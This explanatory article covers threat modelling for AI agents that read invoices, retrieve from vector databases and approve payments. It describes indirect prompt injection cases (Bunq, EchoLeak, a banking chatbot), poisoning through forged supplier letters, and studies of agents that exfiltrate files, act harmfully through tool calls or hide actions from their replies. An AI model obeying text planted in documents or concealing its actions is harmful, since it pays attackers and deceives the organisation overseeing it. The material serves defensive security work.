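# Threat modelling for AI agents that ingest documents, retrieve from vector databases and approve actions

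## How a workflow turns documents into approved actions

Threat modelling means working out in advance how a system could come to harm and what to do about it. Security engineers have long done this for websites, payment systems and office networks, and organisations now also need it for AI agents. An AI agent is software in which a language model (a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece) chooses or proposes actions that other systems carry out. Some agents do clerical work, in which they read incoming documents, look up related text in the organisation's records, and approve or prepare an action such as paying a bill or accepting a client.

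Outsiders write much of what such an agent reads. Suppliers write their own invoices and job applicants write their own CVs, and both have an interest in the decision. A document can give false information to a human reader or a language model, but it can sometimes also redirect the software that processes it. The easiest way to see how is to follow a single document from the inbox to the bank.

### One invoice, from inbox to payment

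Suppose a company receives 3,000 supplier invoices a month by email. An agent checks each one against five passages from the company's records. If the agent recommends payment and the invoice is for $5,000 or less, the company pays it automatically. A clerk decides on larger invoices after reading the agent's summary. The company, the supplier below and all the figures are invented, and a real accounts department will differ in the details.

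Marlow Print sends one of the month's invoices, charging $4,200 for servicing the office printers. The invoice arrives as an email with a sender's address, a subject line, a few lines of text and a PDF attachment. The mail server accepts the email, and a small program that doesn't use a language model saves the attachment and passes it to a parser.

A PDF is a set of drawing instructions that fix where each character goes on the page. The parser turns these back into plain text, including the supplier's name, the invoice number, the amount, the due date and the bank account. If Marlow sent a scan, character-recognition software has to convert the image to text first. The parser extracts whatever text it finds in the file, which can include text that a person looking at the page would not notice.

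The records that the agent consults have already been through the same extraction, followed by further preparation. Suppose that Marlow wrote in March to announce a new hourly rate. The company's software extracted the letter's text and split it into chunks, which are passages of perhaps a few paragraphs that the system stores and looks up as units. A one-page letter may make one or two chunks, and a forty-page contract may make a hundred. An embedding model, which is separate from the agent's language model and usually much smaller, then converted each chunk into an embedding, a list of often a thousand or more numbers that represents the text as a position in space. The embedding model has been trained to place texts with similar meanings close together, so "hourly rate for repairs" ends up near "cost of printer maintenance", although the two phrases share no words.

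The software put these numbers into a vector database, which finds the embeddings closest to a given one. Beside each embedding it stored the chunk's text and whatever labels the developers included, such as a file name and a date. An embedding's position depends on what the chunk is about and doesn't show whether the chunk is true. The database records who wrote a chunk only if someone stored the author's name as a label. In this company the database holds policies, contracts, supplier letters and notes on past decisions.

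The agent's software embeds the new invoice's text with the same embedding model, and the database returns the five stored chunks closest to it. For Marlow these might be a paragraph of the payment policy, two clauses of the maintenance contract, the March letter, and a note about last quarter's bill. The model receives the retrieved text along with the request and answers from it, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Ward and Harguess, 2025) analyses a typical version, in which employees ask questions that are answered from a company's manuals, policies and historical records. The invoice agent uses RAG to make a payment decision instead.

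Ordinary code then assembles the model's input. The system prompt comes first and contains the developers' standing instructions, which here are to compare each invoice with the contract and the policy and to recommend payment or a hold. The request to handle this invoice comes next, followed by the invoice text and the five chunks. A tokenizer splits all of this into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. The model receives one long sequence of these numbers.

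The output is also text, here a short structured record with a recommendation (pay), an amount ($4,200), an account number and a summary of the reasons. Before any money moves, the proposal must pass an approval step, which can be a fixed rule, a model or a person. Marlow's invoice is below the threshold, so a rule checks the amount and the recommendation and approves the payment. The payment system receives a name, an amount and an account number, but not the invoice.

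The agent also writes a note, roughly "Marlow Print, printer servicing, $4,200, paid, rate matches March letter", which the software embeds and adds to the vector database. When Marlow's next invoice arrives, that note may be among the five chunks retrieved. At 3,000 invoices a month, the company adds 36,000 notes a year, so before long much of what the agent consults could be its own earlier output. That output is based on what suppliers wrote.

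### Why text can act as an instruction

The model is supposed to take instructions from the system prompt and the request, and to treat the invoice only as material to work on. But it sometimes follows sentences in a document that are phrased as instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a candidate who hides a line in their CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to approve it for interview.

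This is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the system as a user, and indirect when the text arrives in material that the application feeds to the model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists documents, web pages, emails, code repositories and tool results as possible carriers. It distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, which usually means getting a model to violate its safety policies. A dishonest supplier has little need to jailbreak the agent, because the agent is meant to pay invoices. The supplier also doesn't need an account on the company's systems, only an email address to send the invoice to.

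The weakness lies in that single sequence of tokens. Developers use role tags to label which parts are the system prompt, the user's request and tool output, and training teaches the model to give these roles different weight. Documents and retrieved chunks belong under the tool role, as information to use and never to obey. Some applications paste them into the user's message instead, which removes the label separating them from the user's request. Because the tags are also tokens in the same sequence, and no separate channel carries commands, the distinction between commands and information depends on how well the model has learned to respect the tags.

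Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in the tags of five different roles and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tags surrounded each passage. Since the wording was identical under every tag, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. The researchers then relabelled real user messages as tool output and ran them through four models. The way the messages were written affected the classification more than their new label did. The classifier put the probability of user text at 76% to 88%, depending on the model, and the probability of tool text never exceeded 20%.

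To test whether this affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues hid a fixed command in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied only the text around the command. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent sent out a secret file 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least as user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it registered most. In another experiment, standard injections succeeded 0% to 2% of the time on every model but one. They attribute this resistance to models recognising familiar attacks rather than tracking where text came from. If they are right, good scores on known attacks are a poor guide to how a model will handle a new one. Their internal measurements cover four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may keep the roles apart better.

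### The comparison with SQL injection

Engineers have dealt with a similar problem in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. If a website pastes a visitor's input into an SQL command, the visitor can type SQL and have the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database engine treats the text as a value no matter what it contains. David C writes that these SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, that a decade of breaches led to better defaults, and that the attacks are now rare on websites.

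He thinks it is dangerous to expect a similar fix for prompt injection. Parameterised queries work because a database engine handles commands and values differently. A language model predicts the next token from all the tokens so far, with no built-in separation between instructions and data. Developers can try to detect injections, train models to favour genuine instructions, or mark which text is data, but in his view these methods all try to impose a distinction that the technology inherently lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never go away the way SQL injection largely has.

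David C prefers a comparison with the "confused deputy", a component that holds privileges and that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is, in his phrase, "inherently confusable", so the designer should concentrate on limiting what a confused model can do. He quotes with approval a rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Marlow Print has no authority to move the company's money, so under that rule an agent that has just processed Marlow's PDF should have none either. Yet in the invoice workflow the agent's recommendation is enough to release up to $5,000. Where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that the job may not suit a language model.

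### What training can do

AI developers put more hope in the models themselves. In *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained a model to apply an instruction hierarchy: system prompt first, then application developer, then user, then tool output. Starting from the top, the model should follow each instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranking one. During training, a second model repeatedly wrote low-ranking messages meant to make the first break a high-ranking rule, such as a ban on revealing a PIN, and a short program checked every answer.

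On GPT-5-Mini, the method raised average robustness across 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, robustness rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the testers still succeeded nearly 12% of the time. Quality in ordinary chat fell slightly. Many of the tests also involve a user's message conflicting with a system prompt, which is different from an invoice conflicting with a payment policy. The trained model got the maximum score on an internal test of injections against agents, but that test used a fixed set of attacks.

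Later models have improved further. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find weaknesses before release, and reports that OpenAI's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than the previous Opus model's on every prompt injection test it includes, but also reports that the new model was more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions.

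How much protection this gives depends heavily on the setting and on how often the attacker can try. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's published figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that newer ones have since overtaken. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has an interest in the answer, but its *FrontierBreach* reports that attacks still succeed against every provider's leading models in realistic business tasks.

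Training has made injections much harder, which is consistent with David C's argument. He doubts that the success rate will ever be zero against people who keep trying. A low rate may be fine for an agent that summarises the news, but it is a more serious problem for one that can release $5,000 on the basis of an emailed PDF, particularly as a supplier whose first attempt fails can send another invoice next week.

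### When the document simply lies

Even if training stopped models from ever following orders in documents, Marlow's invoice could still carry the wrong bank account number. A criminal who got into Marlow's email might have changed that one line of the PDF. The file contains a name, an amount, a date and an account number, like any invoice, with no command for a filter to detect or the model to ignore. The agent copies the account number into its proposal, as its developers intended. Because the amount agrees with the contract, the rule approves the payment, and $4,200 goes to the criminal.

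Separating data from commands does not protect against false data, because the company relies on the data as information, not as commands. Similarly, parameterised queries stop a visitor from running commands on a database but do not stop the visitor from storing a false address in it.

False statements can also sit in the vector database until something retrieves them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list misinformation beside indirect prompt injection among the risks of retrieval and memory. Ward and Harguess describe poisoning, an attack in which documents planted during ingestion (the receiving and preparing of documents) corrupt later answers. The person responsible may be an outsider using a legitimate channel, a dishonest insider, or an employee who uploads a bad file in good faith. In the invoice workflow, a forged letter with new bank details for Marlow could lie unused for months until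 an invoice brings it into the top five.

Injected instructions and false facts need different checks. For an instruction, the company can check whether the author has authority to direct the agent, which a supplier never does. Facts are harder to check because the supplier is often the proper source. Only Marlow, for example, can announce its new hourly rate. The company therefore has to compare important claims with something the sender does not control, such as an account number it confirmed with Marlow when the contract began.

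Some sentences fall between fact and instruction. A letter might state that a certain class of invoice no longer needs a purchase order. This is phrased as a fact about company procedure, but it may affect the agent the way an order to skip a check would. Unless the system prompt happens to include a rule about purchase orders, the statement doesn't conflict with any higher-priority instruction, so a model that applied the hierarchy of Guo and colleagues perfectly could still accept it.

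### Four questions

A threat model is a written account of what an organisation wants to protect, who might attack it, by which paths, and what the organisation does about each path. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* organises the work around four questions, paraphrased here: what are we building, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do well enough?

Adam Shostack, a member of that group who developed the questions between 2006 and 2014, prefers to ask what "we are working on" rather than what we are building. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains that "building" implies a team must analyse the whole system, including old parts, before it can make progress. Somebody still has to examine the invoice agent's whole route, from the email to the note in the database, because an attack can enter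 at the parser and do its damage at the approval step, and the team that writes the approval rule may never have touched the parser. A drawing of that route begins to answer the first question, and it is more useful if it also marks the data that outsiders wrote or influenced. Security engineers call this mark taint.

"What can go wrong" is deliberately loose because Shostack wants answers from executives and clerks as well as security specialists. A clerk who has handled supplier fraud may well think of the altered account number before an engineer does. On the third question, he lists four responses to a risk: mitigate it, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. The company could mitigate the risk of a false account number by phoning the supplier whenever the number changes. It could eliminate the risk by ending automatic payment altogether, accept it by bearing the occasional loss on small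 invoices, or transfer it by buying insurance.

Shostack and the Threat Modeling Manifesto differ on the last question. The Manifesto asks whether the team did a "good enough" job, which suits organisations that are new to the practice. Shostack asks whether it was a good job, meaning both effective and efficient. He worries that "good enough" draws attention away from the long term, over which a team can check whether incidents and test findings are becoming fewer or less severe. Both versions allow for repetition, and the Manifesto ranks continuous refinement above a single delivery. A company has to go through the questions again when it switches to a new model, starts accepting a new type of document, or raises the limit for automatic payment to $10,000.

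## How its threats differ from those of a chat assistant

A plain chat assistant answers typed questions using only its training and the current conversation. The invoice agent may use the same language model, but it also looks things up, remembers earlier conversations and acts on other systems. These abilities change who can attack it and what they can gain, so a company's existing threat model for a chat assistant won't fully cover the invoice agent.

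### Seven points of comparison

| Point | Plain chat assistant | Invoice workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Who the attacker is | Usually the person typing | A supplier, or anyone who can send an email posing as one |
| How content gets in | The user types or pastes it | Emails, attachments and chunks from the database |
| Who reads the output before it takes effect | The user | Nobody, up to $5,000; above that, a clerk who sees the agent's summary |
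| Whose authority the system uses | Little beyond the user's own | The company's authority to pay |
| How long an attack lasts | Until the conversation ends | As long as the planted text, or a note based on it, stays in the database |
| How many cases one text can touch | One conversation | Every invoice for which the database returns it |
| What the loss is | False or harmful text, which someone still has to act on | Money, and false records that affect later decisions |

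The typical attacker of a chat assistant is its user, who wants text that the developers prohibited. Early work on prompt injection also assumed that the attacker was the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) dropped this assumption and introduced indirect prompt injection, in which someone else writes the malicious instructions. The attacker could put them on a public web page, email them, or trick a user into pasting them.

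They tried this on their own chat app, which had mock search, email and memory tools, and on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions in a part of the page that the browser doesn't display steered Bing Chat's answers. These demonstrations used 2023 models and produced no success rates, but they showed that the attacker and the user can be different people. The US standards agency NIST (2025) adds that the user is often the one harmed. In the invoice workflow, there may be no user present, because an incoming email starts the process.

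Someone who gets a strange reply from a chat assistant can ignore it, but the payment system acts on the agent's record for a small invoice before anyone has looked at it. For a larger invoice, the clerk reads a summary written by an agent that has already read the supplier's text.

Most attacks on a plain chat assistant end when the user closes the window, but memory can let an attack persist. Greshake and colleagues had their app save part of an injected text to its memory, then reset the app. It behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation, and then it followed the injected text again. The invoice agent's notes and stored letters could have the same effect without anyone asking the agent to read them.

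The reach of a planted text depends on what it resembles. Text inside one invoice affects that invoice, and perhaps the note about it. A forged letter about Marlow Print could affect every Marlow invoice. If a document reads like general payment policy, the agent might retrieve it even for suppliers unconnected to the attacker.

### The confused deputy

A supplier like Marlow can't pay itself from the company's account. If it is dishonest, it has to get the agent to make the payment, which makes the agent the kind of confused deputy that David C describes.

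In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so Tymshare had given it permission to write files in its own directory, which also contained the billing file. One customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system found that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

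The customer had no right to change that file. The compiler did, but for a different purpose, and it had no way to specify to the operating system which of its two authorities it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. A customer could then pass the compiler only a file they already had permission to write to.

Hardy also notes that the compiler's code was correct when programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone added the permission. An agent that only summarises invoices could become a confused deputy in the same way when someone connects it to the payment system.

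The invoice agent also works for two parties. Marlow is entitled to send a bill and state its charges, and the company is entitled to pay. The agent combines input from both into one record, and the payment system can't detect that the account number came from the supplier and the recommendation from the agent. Injected instructions and altered account numbers both exploit this. David C advises designers to treat the impact of an injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Here, the worst case is a stranger releasing payments of up to $5,000 as often as they can send invoices.

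A plain chat assistant gives an attacker much less to exploit than an agent does. Its system prompt may be confidential, and people may trust it because the company's logo appears above the chat window. If the company is a bank, that trust is valuable to an attacker.

### A two-cent transfer at Bunq

The digital bank Bunq's app has an AI assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe an attack that their security company, Blue41, found while testing the assistant.

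The attacker sends the customer €0.02 with a prompt injection in the transfer's description field. Later the customer asks the assistant a routine question, such as one about recent transactions. The assistant's software fetches the transactions, including the attacker's description, and puts them in the model's input. In the demonstration, the model followed the injected instructions and showed the customer a phishing message that posed as the bank's request to log in again. The message appeared inside the bank's own app and could refer to the customer's real transactions, which an ordinary phishing email can't easily do.

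Bunq already had guardrails. According to Vissers and Van hamme, the transaction description passed them because it looked like ordinary data on its own, and it became dangerous only when the assistant put it in context and used it to answer. They discussed remedies with the bank, including keeping unneeded transaction fields out of the model's input and restricting links in its replies. They and the bank then verified that the changes had fixed the problem.

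This was a controlled demonstration of one attack. Vissers and Van hamme report no real victims and no figure for how often the attack worked. They present the testing as help for Bunq, without stating who commissioned or paid for it. Blue41 sells monitoring of AI agents, and a later version of the post, which omits the bank's name, ends by inviting readers to book an introduction. The customer would still have had to fall for the message. tvissers (2026), who submitted the post to the forum Hacker News, agreed in *A €0.01 bank transfer could compromise a banking AI agent* that the attack was "not a one-click account takeover", but pointed out that any normal question that fetched recent transactions could trigger it.

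Bunq's assistant has features from both columns of the table. It looked like a chat assistant, and a person read its reply before any harm occurred. But the attacker was a stranger who never opened the chat window and instead sent text through a payment field. The assistant's reply then carried the bank's name and could draw on the customer's account data. Each transfer put text into only one customer's history, and the loss depended on what that customer did next.

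### Chat assistants that can act

Cases like Bunq's suggest that the comparison is going out of date, since chat assistants now retrieve documents and use tools too. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation for the security project OWASP, traces a progression from simple chat apps through company chatbots with RAG to agents that plan and act. It includes the case of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot in which an outsider sent an email containing a prompt injection. Copilot leaked data using the victim's permissions, without the victim clicking on anything.

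A bank's chatbot in Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) was closer still to the invoice agent, because it could add payees as well as answer questions. The testers, who were customers of the bank, put instructions for the chatbot in an uploaded invoice PDF and in the reference text of small transfers. They combined these injections with cross-site scripting, an old kind of website flaw, to run their code in the customer's banking session. The transfer demonstration relied partly on the user, because the testers repeated some of the instructions in their own chat message. The bank fixed the flaw two days after they reported it.

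Although these cases blur the line between chatbots and agents, a threat model can distinguish systems by where their data comes from and what authority they have. If the company added a chat window to its invoice agent and a clerk typed a request to deal with Marlow's bill, the forged letter and the altered account number would work exactly as before. If the company then kept the window but removed the agent's access to documents and payments, both attacks would fail.

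A chat window gives some protection against bad replies because a person usually reads each one before it can have any effect. At Bunq, a reply could cause harm only through the person who read it. This protects much less against bad actions, because an assistant with tools can send an email or add a payee before the user reads the reply. A threat model therefore also needs to record which actions take effect before anyone sees them, whether the product is sold as a chatbot or an agent.

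### Habits from chat testing

Much of a chat assistant's threat model also applies to agents. Both kinds of system process instructions and data in one sequence of tokens, both can reveal confidential text, and both make mistakes with no attacker involved. An employee who can type requests to the invoice agent could attack it directly, as a chat user would. Better training of the underlying model helps in both cases. However, some testing habits carried over from chat assistants make an agent seem safer than it is.

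Testing an agent only through the chat box can underestimate its exposure to attack, because indirect attacks, which arrive in content the agent reads, may succeed more often. Greshake and colleagues found in 2023 that prompts which Bing Chat's filters caught in the chat box got through when they were placed in a web page. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models. Attacks through the chat succeeded 5.7% of the time on average, against 27.1% for indirect attacks. Where the goal was a prohibited action, the rates were 4.2% and 36.8%. Participants chose their own attacks and the models are now old, so these figures don't predict current rates.

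The same habit can distort how an organisation judges a flaw after someone finds it. The bank in Positive Security's case at first classified the problem as one that users could exploit only against themselves. That would have been reasonable if everything the chatbot read had come from its user.

Another habit is to count harmful replies, which misses harmful tool calls. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models and found that every one sometimes refused a harmful request in its text while carrying it out through a tool call. With safety reminders in the system prompt, 219 such cases remained. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gave five open models matched requests in plain chat and with tools available. Under ordinary prompting, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call, depending on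 the model. Safety reminders cut the rate from 25% to 3% for one model but only from 63% to 39% for another.

In both experiments the user asked for something harmful, so the experiments measure misuse rather than injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers attacks by outsiders. In its competition, an attack normally counted only if the agent performed the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The 464 participants succeeded 8,648 times in about 272,000 attempts, with rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for this kind of single-turn attack,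 not an estimate of how often it happens in practice. A tester who read only the replies would have missed every concealed attack, so the concealment matters more for testing than the success rate.

Harmful output is harder to recognise when an agent handles invoices, because it looks like an ordinary payment instruction. "Pay Marlow Print $4,200" reads the same whether the account number belongs to Marlow or to a criminal, so a test has to compare the proposed payment with what the company owes and to whom.

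Chat testers also usually start each test with an empty conversation. That suits a system without memory, but it would miss a forged letter stored in the database that has no effect until a matching invoice arrives. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. Chu also observes that individually authorised actions can combine to cause harm. For example, an agent might store a supplier's letter in March, write a note that relies on it in April and pay an invoice that matches the note in May. To catch this, a tester has to keep the database as the attack left it and then submit the next invoice.

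## Mapping where outsiders can put content into the workflow

An attacker needs a way to get text into the invoice workflow and something harmful that the text can trigger. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* treats these as the two requirements for exploiting any AI application. A map of the workflow therefore has to show where outsiders' text can enter, where it can do damage, and which routes connect the two. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), an addendum by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) to its 2024 guidelines on AI systems, also suggests mapping workflows to find their weak points.

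The work goes in this order:

1. Draw the data flows, from the arrival of a document to its last effect.
2. List every source that the agent can read.
3. Record who can write to each source, and how the company knows who wrote it.
4. Mark the trust boundaries, where data passes from a party or component with less trust to one with more.
5. Mark the sinks, the steps where data can cause harm.
6. Trace taint from each source to each sink.

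### Drawing the flows

A data-flow diagram has boxes for the people and programs that handle data, another shape for data stores, and arrows for the data moving between them. In the invoice workflow, the boxes include the supplier, the mail server, the parser, the two models, the approval rule, the clerk and the payment system. The vector database is the main store.

The arrows have to follow the data, not the requests. Text that could carry an attack travels from the database to the agent, but an engineer might draw the arrow the other way because the agent requests the chunks. The arrow that takes the agent's notes back into the database is also easy to leave out, because the notes look like record-keeping and play no part in paying the current invoice.

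How much detail to draw is a matter of judgement. A single box for the whole agent hides the parser and the database, but nobody will read or update a diagram that shows every function in the code. A workable test is to split a box when different people can write to its inputs or when its outputs go to different sinks. The mail server and the program that saves attachments can share a box because the same sender controls everything that passes through both. Policies and supplier letters need separate shapes, even though they sit in the same database, because finance staff write the policies and suppliers write the letters.

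### Who can write to each source

| Source | Who can write to it | How the company knows who wrote it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developers | Login and code review | Trusted |
| Payment policy | Finance staff | Login to the policy folder | Trusted |
| Signed contracts | The company and the supplier | An employee files the signed copy | Trusted, for the terms both sides signed |
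| Emails and attachments | Anyone who has the address | At best, a check of the sending domain | Untrusted |
| Supplier letters | Anyone who has the address | The same check, if someone recorded the result | Untrusted |
| Notes on past decisions | The agent, after reading an invoice | The agent's own login | Untrusted |

Authentication establishes where a message came from, but not whether it is true. If a criminal has taken over Marlow's mailbox, the forged invoice passes the domain check. Similarly, the agent's login proves that the agent wrote a note, but the note may paraphrase something Marlow wrote.

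Many companies already classify their data, but those labels can fill the last column only if they show who could have written each piece of data. AmChamSG (2025), the American Chamber of Commerce in Singapore, proposed data classification as one way to set trust boundaries when it commented on the draft of CSA's addendum. A scheme that sorts documents into "public", "internal" and "confidential" covers only who may read them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses separate labels for who may read a piece of data and who could have written it. Both are needed because a document such as Marlow's letter about its prices may be confidential and untrusted at the same time.

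### Entry points that are easy to forget

The sender of an invoice controls more than its visible text. The sender chooses the file name, which the company's software may store beside each chunk, and fills in the PDF's metadata, such as the title and author. Any writing in a scanned image also reaches the model, although the person filing it may see only a picture.

More people can often add files to a shared folder than the team using it realises. For example, a contractor may still have access after their project ends. A supplier portal can seem internal because suppliers log in to it, but its free-text boxes contain whatever they type. Feedback forms also let outsiders put content into the workflow once someone adds the comments to the database or uses them as examples for the agent.

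Connectors, the programs that link an agent to other software, can bring in calendar entries, chat messages, support tickets and descriptions of the tools themselves. The tool's maker writes these descriptions, and the model reads them to decide how to use the tool. In their talk *From Prompts to Pwns*, Lynch and Harang (2025), of NVIDIA's security staff, include tool descriptions in a diagram of an agent's inputs and outputs that they call incomplete. The diagram shows the vector database, conversation history, memory that lasts across sessions and work handed between agents as both inputs and outputs. Anything that is both can carry text from one task into the next, as the agent's own notes do in the invoice workflow.

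They also describe a coding assistant that reads a file of plain-language rules from the project folder and treats them as additional instructions. An accounts department might have an equivalent, such as a page of "tips for the invoice agent" that any employee can edit. The inventory should list that page as a source with many writers and note that the agent follows its instructions.

### Boundaries and sinks

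The obvious trust boundary in the invoice workflow is the first one, where an email from outside reaches the company's mail server. Others lie within the company. After the model reads an invoice, data crosses a boundary when the model's record reaches the approval rule, when its summary reaches the clerk, and when its note enters the database. A network diagram would show none of these internal boundaries, because the company owns the equipment on both sides.

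For sinks, NVIDIA suggests examining any action that needs the user's delegated authority or changes something physical. Payment qualifies, and writing a note to the database deserves the same treatment because the note can affect later decisions.

There is less agreement on whether a screen counts as a sink. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential by default, so their system can run its checks just before tool calls, though they also allow for checking replies. *SPA* (2026) describes another system for controlling what data an agent may use where, and that system checks every item before displaying it. The stricter approach suits the invoice workflow, where a false sentence in the clerk's summary could lead to a larger payment than any made automatically.

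### The taint rule

In taint tracing, every output, including a model's, takes the least trusted label among its inputs. Each field keeps that label until a check outside the model validates that field.

Write T for trusted and U for untrusted. If a step has n inputs with labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the label of its output is

ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ

The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the less trusted of the two, so T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U. If the model reads four trusted chunks and one forged letter, its whole answer is untrusted.

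The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the idea to Denning's 1976 work on information-flow control. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) applied it to systems built on language models, with the same principle that combined information is trusted only if all its sources are.

In an ordinary program, an engineer can often trace a value through the code and confirm that, for example, the invoice number did not affect the account number. Nobody can yet do this reliably inside a language model. Costa and colleagues therefore give each response the combined label of every message and tool description the model received. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) defends the same choice, arguing that no general procedure can decide whether a piece of content influenced a later decision.

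Searching the output for phrases from the invoice wouldn't solve this. *Ghost in the Agent* (Wen, 2026) points out that taint in an agent also spreads when the model rewords a text, when the text influences a decision, and when memory carries it into another session. The agent's note that the "rate matches March letter" may not repeat any sentence from that letter, but it depends on the letter completely.

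The rule also prevents the model from clearing its own output. If the company asks the agent whether its recommendation is safe, the answer is untrusted too, because the agent has read the invoice. The same applies to a second model that reads the invoice. Lynch and Harang's stricter version, "Once tainted, always untrusted", is a good default when drawing the map, because every exception then needs its own entry naming the check and the field it clears.

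For one such check, ordinary code can compare the account number in the agent's record with the numbers the company confirmed with its suppliers. A match makes the account number trusted, but the amount still needs its own comparison with a purchase order. The summary stays untrusted even if both match.

The recommendation is the hardest field to clear. Costa and colleagues let a policy accept a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text, because a single bit cannot carry an injected instruction. But in an approval workflow, that bit is what the attacker wants to control. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) note in *APPA* that a compromised component can still pick a false value from a list of permitted ones.

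*SPA* handles this case by giving an action the label of whatever determined that it should happen. Suppose the payment system took the name, account number and amount from the company's own records, and the agent supplied only the word "pay". Every field would be sound, but the supplier's invoice could still have caused a payment that the company didn't owe.

### Tracing Marlow's invoice, and then someone else's

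In this trace, "Marlow" stands for anyone able to send email in Marlow's name.

| Step | What goes in | Who could have influenced the result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parser extracts the text | Marlow's PDF | Marlow | Untrusted text |
| The database returns five chunks | A policy paragraph, two contract clauses, the March letter, last quarter's note | The company and Marlow | Three trusted chunks and two untrusted ones |
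| The model writes its record | System prompt, request, invoice text, five chunks | The company and Marlow | Untrusted, in every field |
| The rule approves the payment | The amount and the recommendation | The company and Marlow | Untrusted data reaches a sink |
| The agent writes a note to the database | The record | The company and Marlow | Untrusted data reaches a second sink |

The policy paragraph in the second row is trusted because Marlow cannot edit it, but the database retrieved it because it was similar to the text of Marlow's invoice. Marlow therefore had some influence over which part of the policy the agent saw. *SPA*'s treatment of decisions would mark that choice as untrusted, even though the paragraph itself is trusted.

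Suppose that Dalby Cleaning, a firm with no connection to Marlow, sends a bill for $1,900 the following month. Both firms charge an hourly rate for looking after the same office, so the database includes the note about Marlow among the five chunks it returns for Dalby's bill. The model reads the note, and under the taint rule, anything that influenced the note may also have influenced the decision on Dalby's bill.

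A label with only two values wouldn't show this change, because Dalby's own invoice had already made the record untrusted. Costa and colleagues describe a finer label that would show it, the set of people who could have written the data. When two pieces of data are combined, so are their sets. Dalby's record now has the label {company, Dalby, Marlow}, and so does the note that the agent writes about it. Marlow could now influence payments to a firm it may never have heard of.

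These sets can grow quickly. Suppose the first notes each list one supplier, and every new invoice brings up two notes about other suppliers. The next generation of notes can list three suppliers, the one after that seven, and after five generations 63. These are upper limits on how many suppliers could have had an influence, since the sets will often overlap, and most of that influence will be negligible. But a company that treats each invoice as a separate case would not expect that dozens of outsiders could influence one decision.

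The trace also depends on the labels being kept in storage. *Flowsh* (2026) describes a command shell, a program through which an AI agent runs commands on a computer. The shell keeps each file's label after a command ends, so that later sessions can see it, and doesn't let commands change the label. Similarly, the invoice database needs ordinary code to store the set of possible writers beside each note, where the agent can't edit it. Otherwise, text from Marlow, a supplier, will look like the company's own record when it is retrieved.

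### Workflows that choose their own path

How easily a team can do this on paper depends on who decides the order of the steps. NVIDIA sorts systems into four autonomy levels.

| Level | What decides the path | Tracing taint on paper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One request leads to one call to one model | Check what goes into the call |
| 1 | The developers fix a sequence of calls in advance | Follow the single path |
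| 2 | A model picks a branch at points the developers fixed | Follow each branch |
| 3 | A model freely decides which tools to call and when, and can revise its plan | Too many paths to list |

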